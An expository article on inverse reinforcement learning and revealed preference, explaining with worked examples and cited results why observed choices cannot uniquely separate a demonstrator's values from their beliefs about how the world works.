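# Can a learner separate what people value from how they think the world works?

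## Values, beliefs and reasoning as hidden causes of behaviour

Economists and computer scientists have both tried to work out what people value by watching what they do. Economists call this revealed preference analysis, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. Computer scientists usually want it for tasks whose goal nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In both fields, a *learner* (a scientist or a program) tries to infer the values of a *demonstrator* (a person, or sometimes a machine) by watching what the demonstrator does.

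People act on what they want and on what they believe their actions will bring about, and they reason from these to a choice, sometimes badly. Values are hard to infer because the learner sees only the choice. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a delivery drone that can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. A drone with a friendly goal and a bad map may set the pizza down on a highway, and someone who finds it there can't tell from that alone whether the goal or the map was bad.

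### Two doors and a cake

The problem arises even in a much smaller case. A person stands in front of two doors, and there may be cake behind one, both or neither. The person chooses many times, without changing their beliefs about the doors, and picks the left door 73% of the time.

Let *p* be the chance, in the person's opinion, that there is cake behind the left door, and *q* the same for the right door. Let *u* be the value of cake to the person, with finding nothing worth zero. The left door then has an expected value of *pu* and the right door *qu*. Suppose the person picks each door with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value, a rule known as softmax choice. The odds of left over right are exp(*pu*) / exp(*qu*), and the logarithm of those odds is

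(*p* − *q*)*u*

Picking left 73% of the time means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or log-odds of 1. So the learner has found out that (*p* − *q*)*u* = 1. That is one equation with three unknowns in it, and very different people satisfy it:

| | *p* | *q* | *u* | (*p* − *q*)*u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident cake-lover | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Keen cake-lover | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistaken cake-hater | 0.4 | 0.9 | −2 | 1 |

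The confident cake-lover likes cake moderately and is fairly sure where it is. The keen cake-lover wants cake much more but sees little difference between the doors. The cake-hater wants to avoid cake and thinks it is more likely to be behind the right door, which is wrong if cake is really behind the left door nine times in ten. All three pick the left door exactly 73% of the time, so watching them make this choice more times would not tell them apart.

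The same problem arises without the softmax rule, as *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) shows with the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics. A proposer offers to split a sum of money, a responder accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence of a widespread preference for fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer. Each either wants as much money as possible or cares equally about both players' payoffs, and each holds one of three opinions about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Four of the six types offer exactly half. One is a selfish proposer who believes the chance of acceptance rises steadily from zero for an offer of nothing to certainty for an offer of everything. Another is a fair-minded proposer who believes even an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of acceptance.

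Of the four types that offer half, two are selfish and two are fair-minded. If all six types are equally common, an even offer doesn't change the odds that the proposer is selfish. The example shows that inferring fairness from even offers requires an assumption about proposers' beliefs, which the offers don't provide. It doesn't show that real proposers are selfish, because Manski made up the types.

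### The model in symbols

Most work on the problem uses a *Markov decision process*, the standard description of someone making a series of choices with uncertain effects. It has a set of states *s*, the possible ways things can be, and a set of actions *a*. The *dynamics* T(s′ | s, a) are the probabilities that action *a* in state *s* leads to each next state s′. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The *reward function* R(s, a) assigns each action in each state a number that represents how much the demonstrator values it. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The *policy* π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes each action in each state. The learner can observe the policy directly in the demonstrator's behaviour,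 but has to infer the rewards and discounting from it.

People plan with the dynamics they believe in, which needn't be the true ones. Write B(s′ | s, a) for these *believed dynamics*. Softmax choice over many steps then comes down to three equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ B(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions *a*

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

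The *action value* Q(s, a) is what the demonstrator expects to gain in the long run by taking action *a* now and then carrying on as usual. The *value function* V(s) is the value of being in state *s* before choosing an action. It is a softened maximum, which is at least as large as the best action value and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The first equation is called the *soft Bellman equation*. Q and V depend on each other, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Applying the equations repeatedly to any initial guess at Q multiplies the error by at most γ each round. Rewards, believed dynamics and a discount factor therefore determine a single policy. The learner has to work backwards from the policy to its causes, and this proof does not show that only one set of causes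 fits.

The doors fit this scheme. Choosing a door leads to a state with cake, worth *u*, or a state without, worth zero, and the episode ends. With no discounting over such a short walk, Q is *pu* for the left door and *qu* for the right. (With discounting, the log-odds would be γ(*p* − *q*)*u*, and impatience would be another possible cause of the same 73%.) The three agents have identical policies but value standing in front of the doors differently. The value is about 2.1 for the confident cake-lover, 3.3 for the keen one and −0.5 for the cake-hater, who would rather be somewhere else.

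The equations also assume a particular way of reasoning, including how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) gives this reliability its own parameter, α, which multiplies the expected values inside the exponential. At α = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as α grows the choices approach perfect maximisation. The log-odds for the doors become α(*p* − *q*)*u*, so a careful person who cares a little about cake can behave just like a careless person who cares a lot. The equations above set α to 1, which amounts to measuring value in units of the demonstrator's own noise.

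It is also unclear what the noise is. Economists usually attribute it to passing tastes. On some days the person has a reason to prefer the right door that the observer can't see. The usual model in machine learning assumes that the demonstrator places some value on varying the choice. Kang proves that the two models yield the same policy, so records of behaviour can't distinguish them. Others treat the noise as error. The difference matters to anyone who wants to act on the demonstrator's behalf, because the 27% of visits to the right door were good choices at the time if the economists are right, but most of a cake-lover's visits there were mistakes if the noise is error.

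Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent everything between values and behaviour as a single function, the *planner*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes the demonstrator's beliefs, foresight, habits and biases. If a planner F and a reward function R satisfy F(R) = π, the pair (F, R) is a *decomposition* of the policy π. One example of a planner is softmax choice with accurate beliefs. Another has reversed beliefs about the odds, and a third has accurate beliefs but reliably chooses whichever action is worse according to the reward function.

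Real planners can have many parts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, models an agent's choices over repeated rounds with a partner. Its planner has separate terms for the precision of choice, a tendency to repeat actions, the balance between planning to the end and planning one step ahead, and occasional lapses. The method estimates these terms together with the preferences, because a change in the terms can offset a change in the preferences.

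Armstrong and Mindermann stress that human departures from rationality are systematic and not just noisy. Their list includes inconsistency over time, loss aversion, forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs. A learner that treats such errors as random will therefore misread repeated mistakes as preferences. (They also prove that favouring simple decompositions doesn't pick out the right one.)

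### True dynamics and believed dynamics

A learner can generally find out how the world works by watching what happens after people act. If people open the left door a thousand times and find cake 900 times, the true chance of cake is close to 0.9, regardless of who opened the door or why.

The learner can't tell from the thousand openings how the demonstrator *thinks* the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, explain why the usual method fails. To fit a model of the dynamics, a program needs examples of a state, an action and the state that came next. To fit a model of someone's beliefs, it would need the next state that the person expected, which may never have occurred if the belief was false. Instead, the learner has the action, which reflects the expectation only indirectly and in combination with what the person wanted. A person who has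 seen a thousand cakes may have noticed where they are, but the learner would have to assume this, because the record shows only doors and cakes.

False beliefs about dynamics are common. Reddy and colleagues mention tennis players who hit the ball into the net and drivers who skid on ice. They also cite a classic study in which people's judgements about thrown objects were closer to Aristotelian physics than to Newton's, because people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. Similar questions arise about machines. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) distinguishes what a trained agent understands of the world from what it values, and notes that different dynamics can produce identical value functions and optimal policies.

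Confusing the two kinds of dynamics can lead a learner to infer the opposite of what a person values. Suppose the true chances of cake are 0.9 on the left and 0.4 on the right, and that the person is the cake-hater. A learner that has measured the true chances, and assumes the person shares them, solves (0.9 − 0.4)*u* = 1 and gets *u* = 2. It concludes that the person likes cake, even though its measurements and arithmetic are correct.

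### Identifiability and too little data

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, roughly asks whether we would know the quantity if we knew the whole population from which the data come. Two explanations that predict exactly the same data are *observationally equivalent*, and we cannot tell them apart with any amount of that data. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined "identifiability" in 1949. According to *A general theory of identification* (2020), he wanted to clearly separate the problems caused by finite samples from the limits that remain with infinitely many observations.

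The door example has both kinds of problem. After ten visits, seven of them to the left, the true rate might be 73% or 50%. After a thousand visits, the learner knows the rate to within about three percentage points, and after a million, it knows that the log-odds are within about 0.005 of 1. But it has still learned nothing about how to divide that 1 between beliefs and values. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) give a simple statistical example of the same problem. If a measurement has an average of μ₁ − μ₂, enough measurements will reveal the difference, but infinitely many pairs of μ₁ and μ₂ have that difference.

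Even when a quantity is provably identifiable, the available data may not be enough to estimate it. Helzner tested a model of choice on simulated data and found that choices under uncertainty gave precise estimates of the parameter α but didn't separate beliefs from utilities, because a change in one could be offset by a change in the other. Adding choices with stated probabilities, which don't depend on the agent's beliefs, made the utilities identifiable in principle. But with the total number of choices held equal, the range of uncertainty about the utilities narrowed by less than 1%.

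In a world with 10 states and 3 actions, the policy has 20 free numbers, because the three action probabilities in each state sum to one, leaving two free. The reward function has 30 numbers, one for each combination of state and action. The believed dynamics have 270, because each of those combinations has ten probabilities that sum to one, leaving nine free. The learner therefore has to recover 300 numbers (301 with the discount factor) from 20. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses a slightly different tally, which gives 321 numbers to recover from 20 for a world of this size.

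The count alone rules out a unique answer, because the policy varies continuously with the rewards and the believed probabilities, and no continuous function from 300 dimensions into 20 can give every input its own output. The count doesn't measure how much the ambiguity matters. Adding 1 to every reward leaves all the choices unchanged, so failing to detect it does no harm. Failing to distinguish a cake-lover from a cake-hater is much worse, and the trade-off behind that failure is general, not specific to the doors. Even knowing the believed dynamics wouldn't quite solve the problem, since the 30 rewards still outnumber the policy's 20 dimensions.

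### Why anyone wants the parts separately

Even if behaviour reveals only a person's policy, a program can learn to imitate the person without representing their values, and for some purposes this works well. Armstrong and Mindermann give three situations in which a reward function is more useful than a policy: when the system must outperform people, when it must work in a new environment, and when someone needs to understand what it is doing.

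In the doors example, where the true chances of cake are 0.9 on the left and 0.4 on the right, a program that copies the 73% policy finds cake on about 77% of its visits, whichever of the three people it is copying. It could do better for the cake-lover by always going left, which yields cake 90% of the time, and better for the cake-hater by always going right, which yields cake only 40% of the time. By copying them, it reproduces the cake-lover's noise and the cake-hater's false belief. To improve on the policy, the program needs the sign of *u*, which determines which door is better.

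Predicting what people will do in new circumstances also requires separating their values from their beliefs. If each person is offered a cake outright, at a price worth 3 on the scale of *u*, then by the softmax rule the confident cake-lover buys it 27% of the time, the keen cake-lover 88%, and the cake-hater less than 1%. A learner who had only watched them at the doors, even for years, could not predict these differences.

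Rawat and Rust describe a real case. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so there was little past behaviour under other rates to copy. Economists instead estimated what car owners value under the existing tax and computed how they would behave under different ones. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions. Rawat and Rust's survey also includes an example from robotics. A simulated four-legged "ant" trained by imitation failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. When the ant was instead given a reward function inferred by a method designed to make it carry over to new conditions, it developed a new crawling gait.

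Separating out beliefs is also useful, because a false belief and an unwelcome value call for different responses. The cake-hater would want to know that the cake is usually on the left, and doesn't need a system that fetches cake more efficiently or tries to change anyone's tastes.

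## What behaviour reveals about values when the dynamics are known

Suppose the learner knows the dynamics, and the demonstrator believes in the same dynamics and follows the softmax rule with a known discount factor. In the world with 10 states and 3 actions, there are still 30 rewards but only 20 free numbers in the policy, so ten degrees of freedom in the rewards remain undetermined.

### From choice frequencies to rewards

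Under the softmax rule, log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). The value V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it drops out when we compare two actions *a* and *b*:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Choices reveal only these differences in action values, because adding 5 to every action value in a state would leave the choices there unchanged.

Noise in the choices helps the learner. If a perfect maximiser always goes left, the learner knows only that left is at least as good as right, which would also be true if nothing had any value. How often a softmax chooser goes left also shows how much the two options differ in value.

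To get from action values to rewards, the learner can rearrange the soft Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V is the only unknown on the right side of the formula. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that V can be replaced with any function *v* that assigns a number to each state. The resulting reward function produces exactly the observed policy and has *v* as its value function.

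With the new reward, the value of each action is log π(a | s) + v(s). The softened maximum over actions is then v(s) + log Σₐ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So *v* solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution. The ten undetermined numbers are therefore the values of the ten states.

### Potential shaping

Any two reward functions that fit the same policy differ only in the choice of *v*. If *h* is the first value function minus the second, the two rewards are related by

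R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

This change to the reward is called *potential shaping*, and *h* is the *potential*. Each move from a state s to the next state s′ subtracts h(s) from the demonstrator's reward and adds h(s′), discounted by one step. The subtraction at the following move cancels that addition, so over a long walk only the first subtraction is left, and no choice can affect it.

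The confident cake-lover values cake at 2 and correctly believes that the chance of cake is 0.9 on the left and 0.4 on the right. Opening a door has no value in itself. It leads to a room with or without cake, and the episode ends there, with no discounting. If the room with cake has a potential of 2 and everything else has a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 2 − 2 = 0 for cake, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for opening the left door, and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for opening the right door. These are the values of someone who is indifferent to cake but likes opening doors, especially the left one. Raising the potential of the room with cake to 4 gives the values of someone who dislikes cake and likes opening doors even more.

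| | Opening left | Opening right | Cake | Goes left | Goes left after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake-lover | 0 | 0 | 2 | 73% | 27% |
| Door-lover | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Door-lover who dislikes cake | 3.6 | 1.6 | −2 | 73% | 95% |

For all three people, the left door has an action value of 1.8 and the right door 0.8, so they behave identically. However, their rewards are equivalent only under these dynamics. The last column shows what happens if someone swaps the chances of cake behind the two doors and tells everyone. The cake-lover now prefers the right door, the door-lover behaves as before, and the door-lover who dislikes cake goes left even more often.

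Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 as a way to add hints to a reward function, and proved that it leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. This is compatible with the last column because their version, as Cao and colleagues describe it, attaches the bonus to the state that the demonstrator actually reaches. After the swap, a bonus of 2 for reaching the room with cake still depends on reaching that room. The door-lover's 1.8 is the average of that bonus under the old dynamics, and it stays attached to the left door.

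Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in this kind of model. Cao and colleagues then described the full set of equivalent rewards for inverse reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In this version, behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and changes to the reward in situations that the demonstrator has no chance of reaching.

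### The logarithm of the policy

The simplest choice of *v* is zero in every state. The formula then gives R(s, a) = log π(a | s), so the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. At the doors, this is −0.31 for left, −1.31 for right and 0 for cake.

This reward fits any softmax chooser's behaviour perfectly, whatever the person wants, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a learner has found someone's aims. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call it "myopic", because every state has a value of zero and the future doesn't affect the choice. It therefore leads to the same policy under any dynamics. A program that adopted it would still go left 73% of the time after the swap, as would a program that had copied the cake-lover's behaviour without inferring any reward.

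### Rewards that depend only on the state

Even a learner that knows the chance of cake behind each door can work out what cake is worth only if people care about what is behind the doors and not about opening them. Many methods make a general version of this assumption by using a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. This rules out both door-lovers, because they value two actions in the same state differently.

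The assumption removes the ambiguity only if the dynamics are varied enough. Shaping turns one state-only reward into another only if the expected potential of the next state is the same for every action. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward is identifiable, up to an added constant, exactly when only constant potentials have this property. The doors meet this condition, because 90% and 40% chances of cake give the same expected potential only if cake and no cake have equal potentials. If both doors had a 50% chance of cake, every potential would have the property. People would then pick each door half the time whatever they thought of cake, so the learner could infer nothing about their tastes.

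When every action has only one possible outcome, the reward is identifiable if and only if chains of links join all the states. Two states are linked if, from some state, one action leads to the first and another leads to the second. For example, if someone spends every day at the office or the library and every night at home or at a friend's flat, the two day places are linked and so are the two night places, but no link joins day to night. The learner can discover that this person prefers the library to the office, but not whether they prefer days to nights, because adding 1 to the reward for both day places and subtracting 1/γ from the reward for both night places changes no choices.

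When outcomes are random, it can take more actions to determine what someone values. If the doors might hide cake, pie or nothing, a single comparison between two doors can't determine the value of both cake and pie.

The state-only assumption has the advantage that behaviour can contradict it. With 10 states and 3 actions, a state-only reward has 10 values, one per state, but must fit 20 independent comparisons between actions. For many policies, no state-only reward fits them all.

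*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, is designed to learn the reward separately from the potential, so that the reward will carry over to new dynamics. One program imitates the demonstrator, while another, the *discriminator*, is trained to distinguish the imitator's moves from the demonstrator's. The discriminator scores each move as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where one neural network supplies the reward *g* and another the potential *h*. This method produced the reward that let the simulated ant crawl after losing the use of two legs.

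Kang shows that if training succeeds completely, the score for each move equals log π(a | s). Training therefore recovers only the logarithm of the policy, and separating *g* from *h* takes further assumptions. Kang's proof that *g* matches the true reward up to a constant requires a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic outcomes, linked states and training that reaches its exact optimum. If *g* can depend on the action, then for any *h* there is a *g* that fits. If outcomes are random, the score depends on which state comes next but log π(a | s) doesn't, so an exact match may be impossible.

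### Anchor actions

Rewards often do depend on the action, for instance when actions cost money. Economists then usually assume they already know the reward for one action in each state, called the *anchor action*. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the modeller specifies its cost in advance.

In the world with 10 states, ten known rewards make up exactly for the ten unknown state values. If the anchor action *a*₀ has a reward of zero, the soft Bellman equation becomes

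V(s) = γ Σ T(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′) − log π(a₀ | s)

The learner knows everything in this equation except V, and Kang proves that the equation has exactly one solution. Once the learner has V, the earlier formula gives the reward for every action.

Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) that uses this idea. At each episode, a reader either reads on or leaves. Leaving is the anchor and brings no reward at the time or afterwards, so its action value is zero and V(s) is −log π(leave | s).

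Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of readers read episode 10 when they get to it, and that γ is 0.95. The action value of reading it is log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20. What this means for episode 10 itself depends on what comes next:

- If episode 11 is weak and only 50% of readers go on to read it, the value of getting there is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The reward for reading episode 10 is then 2.20 − 0.95 × 0.69 = 1.54, so people enjoy it.
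- If episode 11 is strong and 95% read it, the value of getting there is about 3.00. The reward for reading episode 10 is then 2.20 − 0.95 × 3.00 = −0.65, so people put up with it to get to episode 11.

Lee and colleagues combined the anchor with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and used the chapters' text to describe the states. They concluded that free access can help readers who are willing to pay get through weaker episodes, which can lead to more purchases later, and that publishers should put paywalls at the most engaging episodes. According to Rawat and Rust, the study also showed that a model fitted to a control group could accurately predict how a treatment group's behaviour changed in a field experiment. This result supports the model as a whole but doesn't directly test the anchor, because some predictions are the same for all equivalent rewards.

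Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences over actions the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards, and possibly wrong predictions, even when the model fits perfectly. Kang's description is reasonable if the aim is only to reproduce behaviour under the same dynamics, but the anchor is a factual claim if the aim is to learn what people value. Suppose a rival serial starts in the week of episode 11, which makes leaving at that point worth 2. In the case where half of readers go on, the value of reaching episode 11 is now 2.69, and the reward for reading episode 10 is −0.36 instead of 1.54. Readers' choices are the same either way, so more records of them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

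Other assumptions can reduce the ambiguity. A deadline helps if the reward doesn't change over time and the learner knows what the final state is worth. Choices at the last step then reveal differences in immediate reward, because the learner already knows the value of what follows. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies at all steps together determine the reward up to a constant, as long as the demonstrator can reach every state by a common step and the available paths are varied enough. They also show that watching the same person in a sufficiently different environment can achieve this. The learner can also treat the reward as a weighted sum of a few listed features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the combinations of weights that behaviour can't reveal are the same whatever the demonstrator's actual weights are, so a learner that knows the dynamics can work out in advance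 which ones it will be unable to learn.

### Where the dynamics enter

All these calculations use the dynamics the demonstrator believes in, and so far the learner has known them. Suppose instead that episode 10 ends on a cliffhanger and readers wrongly expect a strong episode 11. They don't enjoy episode 10, which has a reward of −0.65 for them, but 90% read it because of what they expect next. A learner that knows episode 11 is weak, and assumes readers know this too, calculates a reward of 1.54 for episode 10 and concludes that they enjoy it.

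Changing the rule for choosing among equivalent rewards wouldn't fix this. The learner finds the set of equivalent rewards by combining every possible potential with the dynamics it assumes the demonstrator believes in. If it is wrong about those beliefs, the set usually doesn't contain the demonstrator's real reward, so the learner gets the demonstrator's values wrong whichever reward it chooses.

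## What behaviour reveals about beliefs when the rewards are known

A learner that already knows what someone wants can try to work out what they believe. Suppose it knows that cake is worth 2 to the person at the two doors, who picks the left door 73% of the time. Then 2(*p* − *q*) = 1, so the person thinks cake is 50 percentage points more likely on the left. If cake is worth −2 to them, they must think it is 50 points more likely on the right, so a learner that knows the reward can detect the cake-hater's mistake. The learner still can't determine either probability separately. If cake is worth 2, for example, chances of 0.9 on the left and 0.4 on the right fit the choices, but so do 0.6 and 0.1.

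Watching someone pursue a single goal usually reveals too little to identify their beliefs about how the world works, even if they plan many steps ahead. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues) gives the example of a maze with one goal and no randomness, where a square's value depends only on its number of steps from the goal. Suppose a corridor forks, and both branches lead to squares five steps from the goal. A walker whose map swaps the two branches and a walker with a correct map both value the branches equally, so they behave identically. Their behaviour would differ only if someone moved the goal closer to one of the squares. Computer scientists call such a pair of maps *value-equivalent*.

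More goals reveal more about the agent's beliefs because its choices under each goal depend on a different part of how it thinks the world works. How much they reveal depends on which goals the learner can set, and on whether it sees only the agent's choices or also the values behind them.

### Best actions under every reward

In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) works out what a learner could discover from ideal choice data. The agent is a perfect maximiser. For every reward function in some class, the learner knows which actions the agent considers best in each state, but never sees a numerical value.

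In the first class, rewards depend on the state and the action. The learner can therefore pay the person at the doors to open the right-hand one, and raise the fee until they switch. Someone who values cake at 2 and thinks it is 50 percentage points more likely to be on the left will switch when the fee passes 1. So even a perfect maximiser's choices reveal how much better they think one option is than the other, if the learner sees those choices under enough rewards. Batra proves the general result that if two sets of dynamics give the same best actions for every reward of this kind, they also give the same difference in value between any two actions, whatever fixed policy the agent follows afterwards.

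However, the fee measures only *p* − *q*, so it is the same for 0.9 and 0.4 as for 0.6 and 0.1. Changing the value of cake doesn't help tell these pairs apart, because the fee for both changes in the same proportion.

Batra gives a formula for everything that remains hidden. Let B(s, a) be the row of probabilities that the agent assigns to the next states after taking action *a* in state *s*. Other dynamics B′ give the same best actions for every reward on states and actions exactly when

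B′(s, a) = [B(s, a) + (L_s − I_s)/γ] L⁻¹

for some invertible matrix L whose rows each sum to 1. Here I is the identity matrix, and the subscript *s* picks out the row for that state. The same L must work for every state and action, and B′ must not contain negative probabilities. The value function under B′ is L times the value function under B. So L mixes the values of different states together, and the formula alters the transition probabilities to compensate.

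The dynamics in such a family can be very different. Suppose someone keeps a boat on a lake and decides each evening whether to anchor it or let it drift. The boat is on either the east or the west shore, and the discount factor is 0.5 per day. Here are two opinions about the chance that the boat will be on the same shore the next morning:

| | Anchored | Drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Calm lake | 0.9 | 0.8 |
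| Windy lake | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These opinions satisfy the formula, with 0.75 on the diagonal of L and 0.25 elsewhere. An owner who thinks the boat nearly always stays put therefore makes the same choices as one who thinks it usually crosses the lake, whatever each shore is worth and however much the owner dislikes anchoring. Suppose the east shore is worth 1 more per day than the west, and the owner plans to anchor every evening. On the calm lake, being in the east is worth 1.67 more in the long run, and anchoring there raises the chance of staying by 0.1. On the windy lake, being in the east is worth only 0.83 more, because the boat will soon leave, but anchoring raises the chance of staying by 0.2. The discounted benefit of anchoring for one night is about 0.083 on both lakes.

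Softmax choosers with these two opinions would also behave identically. Replacing V with LV leaves every difference between an action value and the state's value unchanged, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Recording how often the owner anchors would therefore not reveal which opinion the owner holds.

If every transition has a positive probability, the family of equivalent dynamics has n(n − 1) dimensions near the agent's own, where *n* is the number of states. In the world with 10 states and 3 actions, the learner can't determine 90 of the 270 free numbers in the believed dynamics, even after seeing the best actions for every possible reward on states and actions. If every state has the same number of actions, the undetermined share is one divided by that number, because each extra action adds comparisons that equivalent dynamics must preserve.

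The learner can do much better if the reward can also depend on the next state, because it can then offer bets. Suppose the owner wins 1 if an anchored boat is on the same shore the next morning and loses 9 if it isn't, and nothing else has any value. Someone who believes in the calm lake thinks the bet is fair and is indifferent between anchoring the boat and letting it drift. Someone who believes in the windy lake expects to lose 6 by anchoring, so they let the boat drift. Batra uses the same idea to prove that behaviour under such rewards reveals every row of probabilities in every state with at least two actions. This works because, whenever two possible rows differ, some bet is fair under one but not the other.

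When a state has only one action, the learner has to rely on choices made in other states. It can fail to identify the transition probabilities from that state only if rewarding visits to the state would never change the best action in any state, which is rare. If at least one state offers a real choice, rewards of this kind identify almost all dynamics with strictly positive probabilities.

Behaviour reveals the least about beliefs when rewards depend only on the current state. Batra gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the second action is always more likely to lead to the second state. Under one set of dynamics, it raises that chance by 0.4 from the first state and by 0.2 from the second. Under the other, it raises the chance by 0.1 and 0.3. A perfect maximiser takes the second action under both whenever the second state has the higher reward, so its choices don't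 reveal the sizes of the effects. In general, two sets of dynamics are indistinguishable under state-only rewards exactly when each deterministic policy is best for the same set of rewards under both. Although state-only rewards made values easier to infer, they leave the learner with fewer tests of beliefs, which makes beliefs harder to infer.

All of these results assume that the learner and the agent divide the world into the same states and actions. The learner must also know the best actions for infinitely many rewards, whereas real records usually contain one action at a time, in the states someone happened to visit, for a handful of tasks. Batra leaves open how much a finite set of well-chosen rewards would reveal.

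### Reading an agent's values directly

Letcher and colleagues consider a learner that knows the agent's policy, the rewards for each goal, and the agent's numerical action values for each goal. In the door example, this learner would see that opening the left door has a value of 1.8. Since cake is worth 2 and an empty room is worth 0, *p* must be 0.9. From choices alone, the learner could have inferred only the difference between 1.8 and 0.8.

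In their version of the model, the agent receives its reward on reaching the next state. Let M(s′, g) be the value of arriving in state s′ when the goal is *g*, which consists of the reward there plus the discounted value of continuing. The Bellman equation then becomes

Q(s, a, g) = Σ B(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g), summing over next states s′

Each goal supplies one linear equation for every state and action. Together, the goals give a matrix M with a row for each goal and a column for each state. The learner can read Q and calculate M, so only the believed probabilities are unknown. The equations have a unique solution if the columns of M are linearly independent, which requires at least as many goals as states. In the maze with one goal, two squares equally far from the exit have identical columns, so the learner can't tell which of them an action is believed to lead to.

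Restrictions on what can happen next reduce the number of goals needed:

| What each action can lead to | Number of goals that suffices |
|---|---|
| One state, with no randomness | 1 |
| At most N states, which the learner can list | N − 1 |
| At most N states, which the learner can't list | 2N − 1 |
| Any of the *n* states | *n* |

These numbers apply to almost all reward functions. In a world without randomness, the learner only has to find the state whose arrival value matches the action's value, so one goal is enough unless two states have the same arrival value. The maze has such ties, and adding a little random noise to each square's reward breaks them. Observing more policies or discount factors can't generally replace extra goals. For any number of states from four up, there are worlds where a single goal leaves the dynamics undetermined even if the learner knows the action values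 for every policy and every discount factor.

Letcher and colleagues introduce *P-learning* to solve the equations. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts an agent's action values until they fit the world it experiences, whereas P-learning keeps the action values fixed and adjusts a guess about the dynamics until the Bellman equation holds as nearly as possible. If there are too few goals, the basic version for finite worlds converges to the solution closest to its initial guess, so part of the answer comes from the learner's guess rather than from the agent.

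They tested the theory in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells:

- When moves always succeeded, one goal with added noise was enough to recover the dynamics exactly.
- In a windy version, half of all moves went off at a right angle to the chosen direction. With four goals, a policy planned inside the recovered dynamics came within about 1% of the best possible result on two new goals. The learner already knew that each move could end only in the same cell or one of its four neighbours, so four goals is the number the theory gives.
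- In a version where four cells teleported the agent to a random cell in the opposite room, 20 goals brought the policy within about 0.1% of the best result, although the theory guarantees success only with 68.

In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the agent trained on just four goals, each a position for its fingertip. Its action values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error in the extracted dynamics was only 0.00012. Policies planned using those dynamics were close to optimal even for reaching a given speed of rotation, which the agent had never trained to do. The theory for continuous worlds of this kind requires infinitely many goals, so something else must have helped, possibly the form of the model. It predicts the next state as the current state plus a learned change that starts near zero, which is a sensible first guess for an arm that moves smoothly.

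These experiments compared the extracted dynamics with the true ones. They show that the agents' values contained accurate information about the world, but they don't directly test whether the method can recover a false belief. A result from MountainCar, in which a car has to climb out of a valley, hints that it might. One agent trained on four positions and another on four speeds, and the dynamics extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The agents may have shared a misconception, or the extraction may have introduced the same error twice.

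Engineers can query a trained network for the value it assigns to any action in any state, but nobody can do this with a person. The results also don't cover artificial agents that never learn action values or that see only part of their environment.

### Agents that succeed at many goals

A learner can recover more from choices alone when goals take several steps, because such goals can work as bets on the dynamics. Suppose someone will open the left door ten times, with a fresh chance of cake each time, and can win a prize by correctly betting on whether they will find at least *k* cakes or fewer than *k*. If they bet on at least 9 when *k* = 9 and on fewer than 10 when *k* = 10, they must think the chance of cake is between about 0.84 and 0.93. A longer series of visits would narrow this range. The learner only needs to know that the person wants the prize, not how much they want it.

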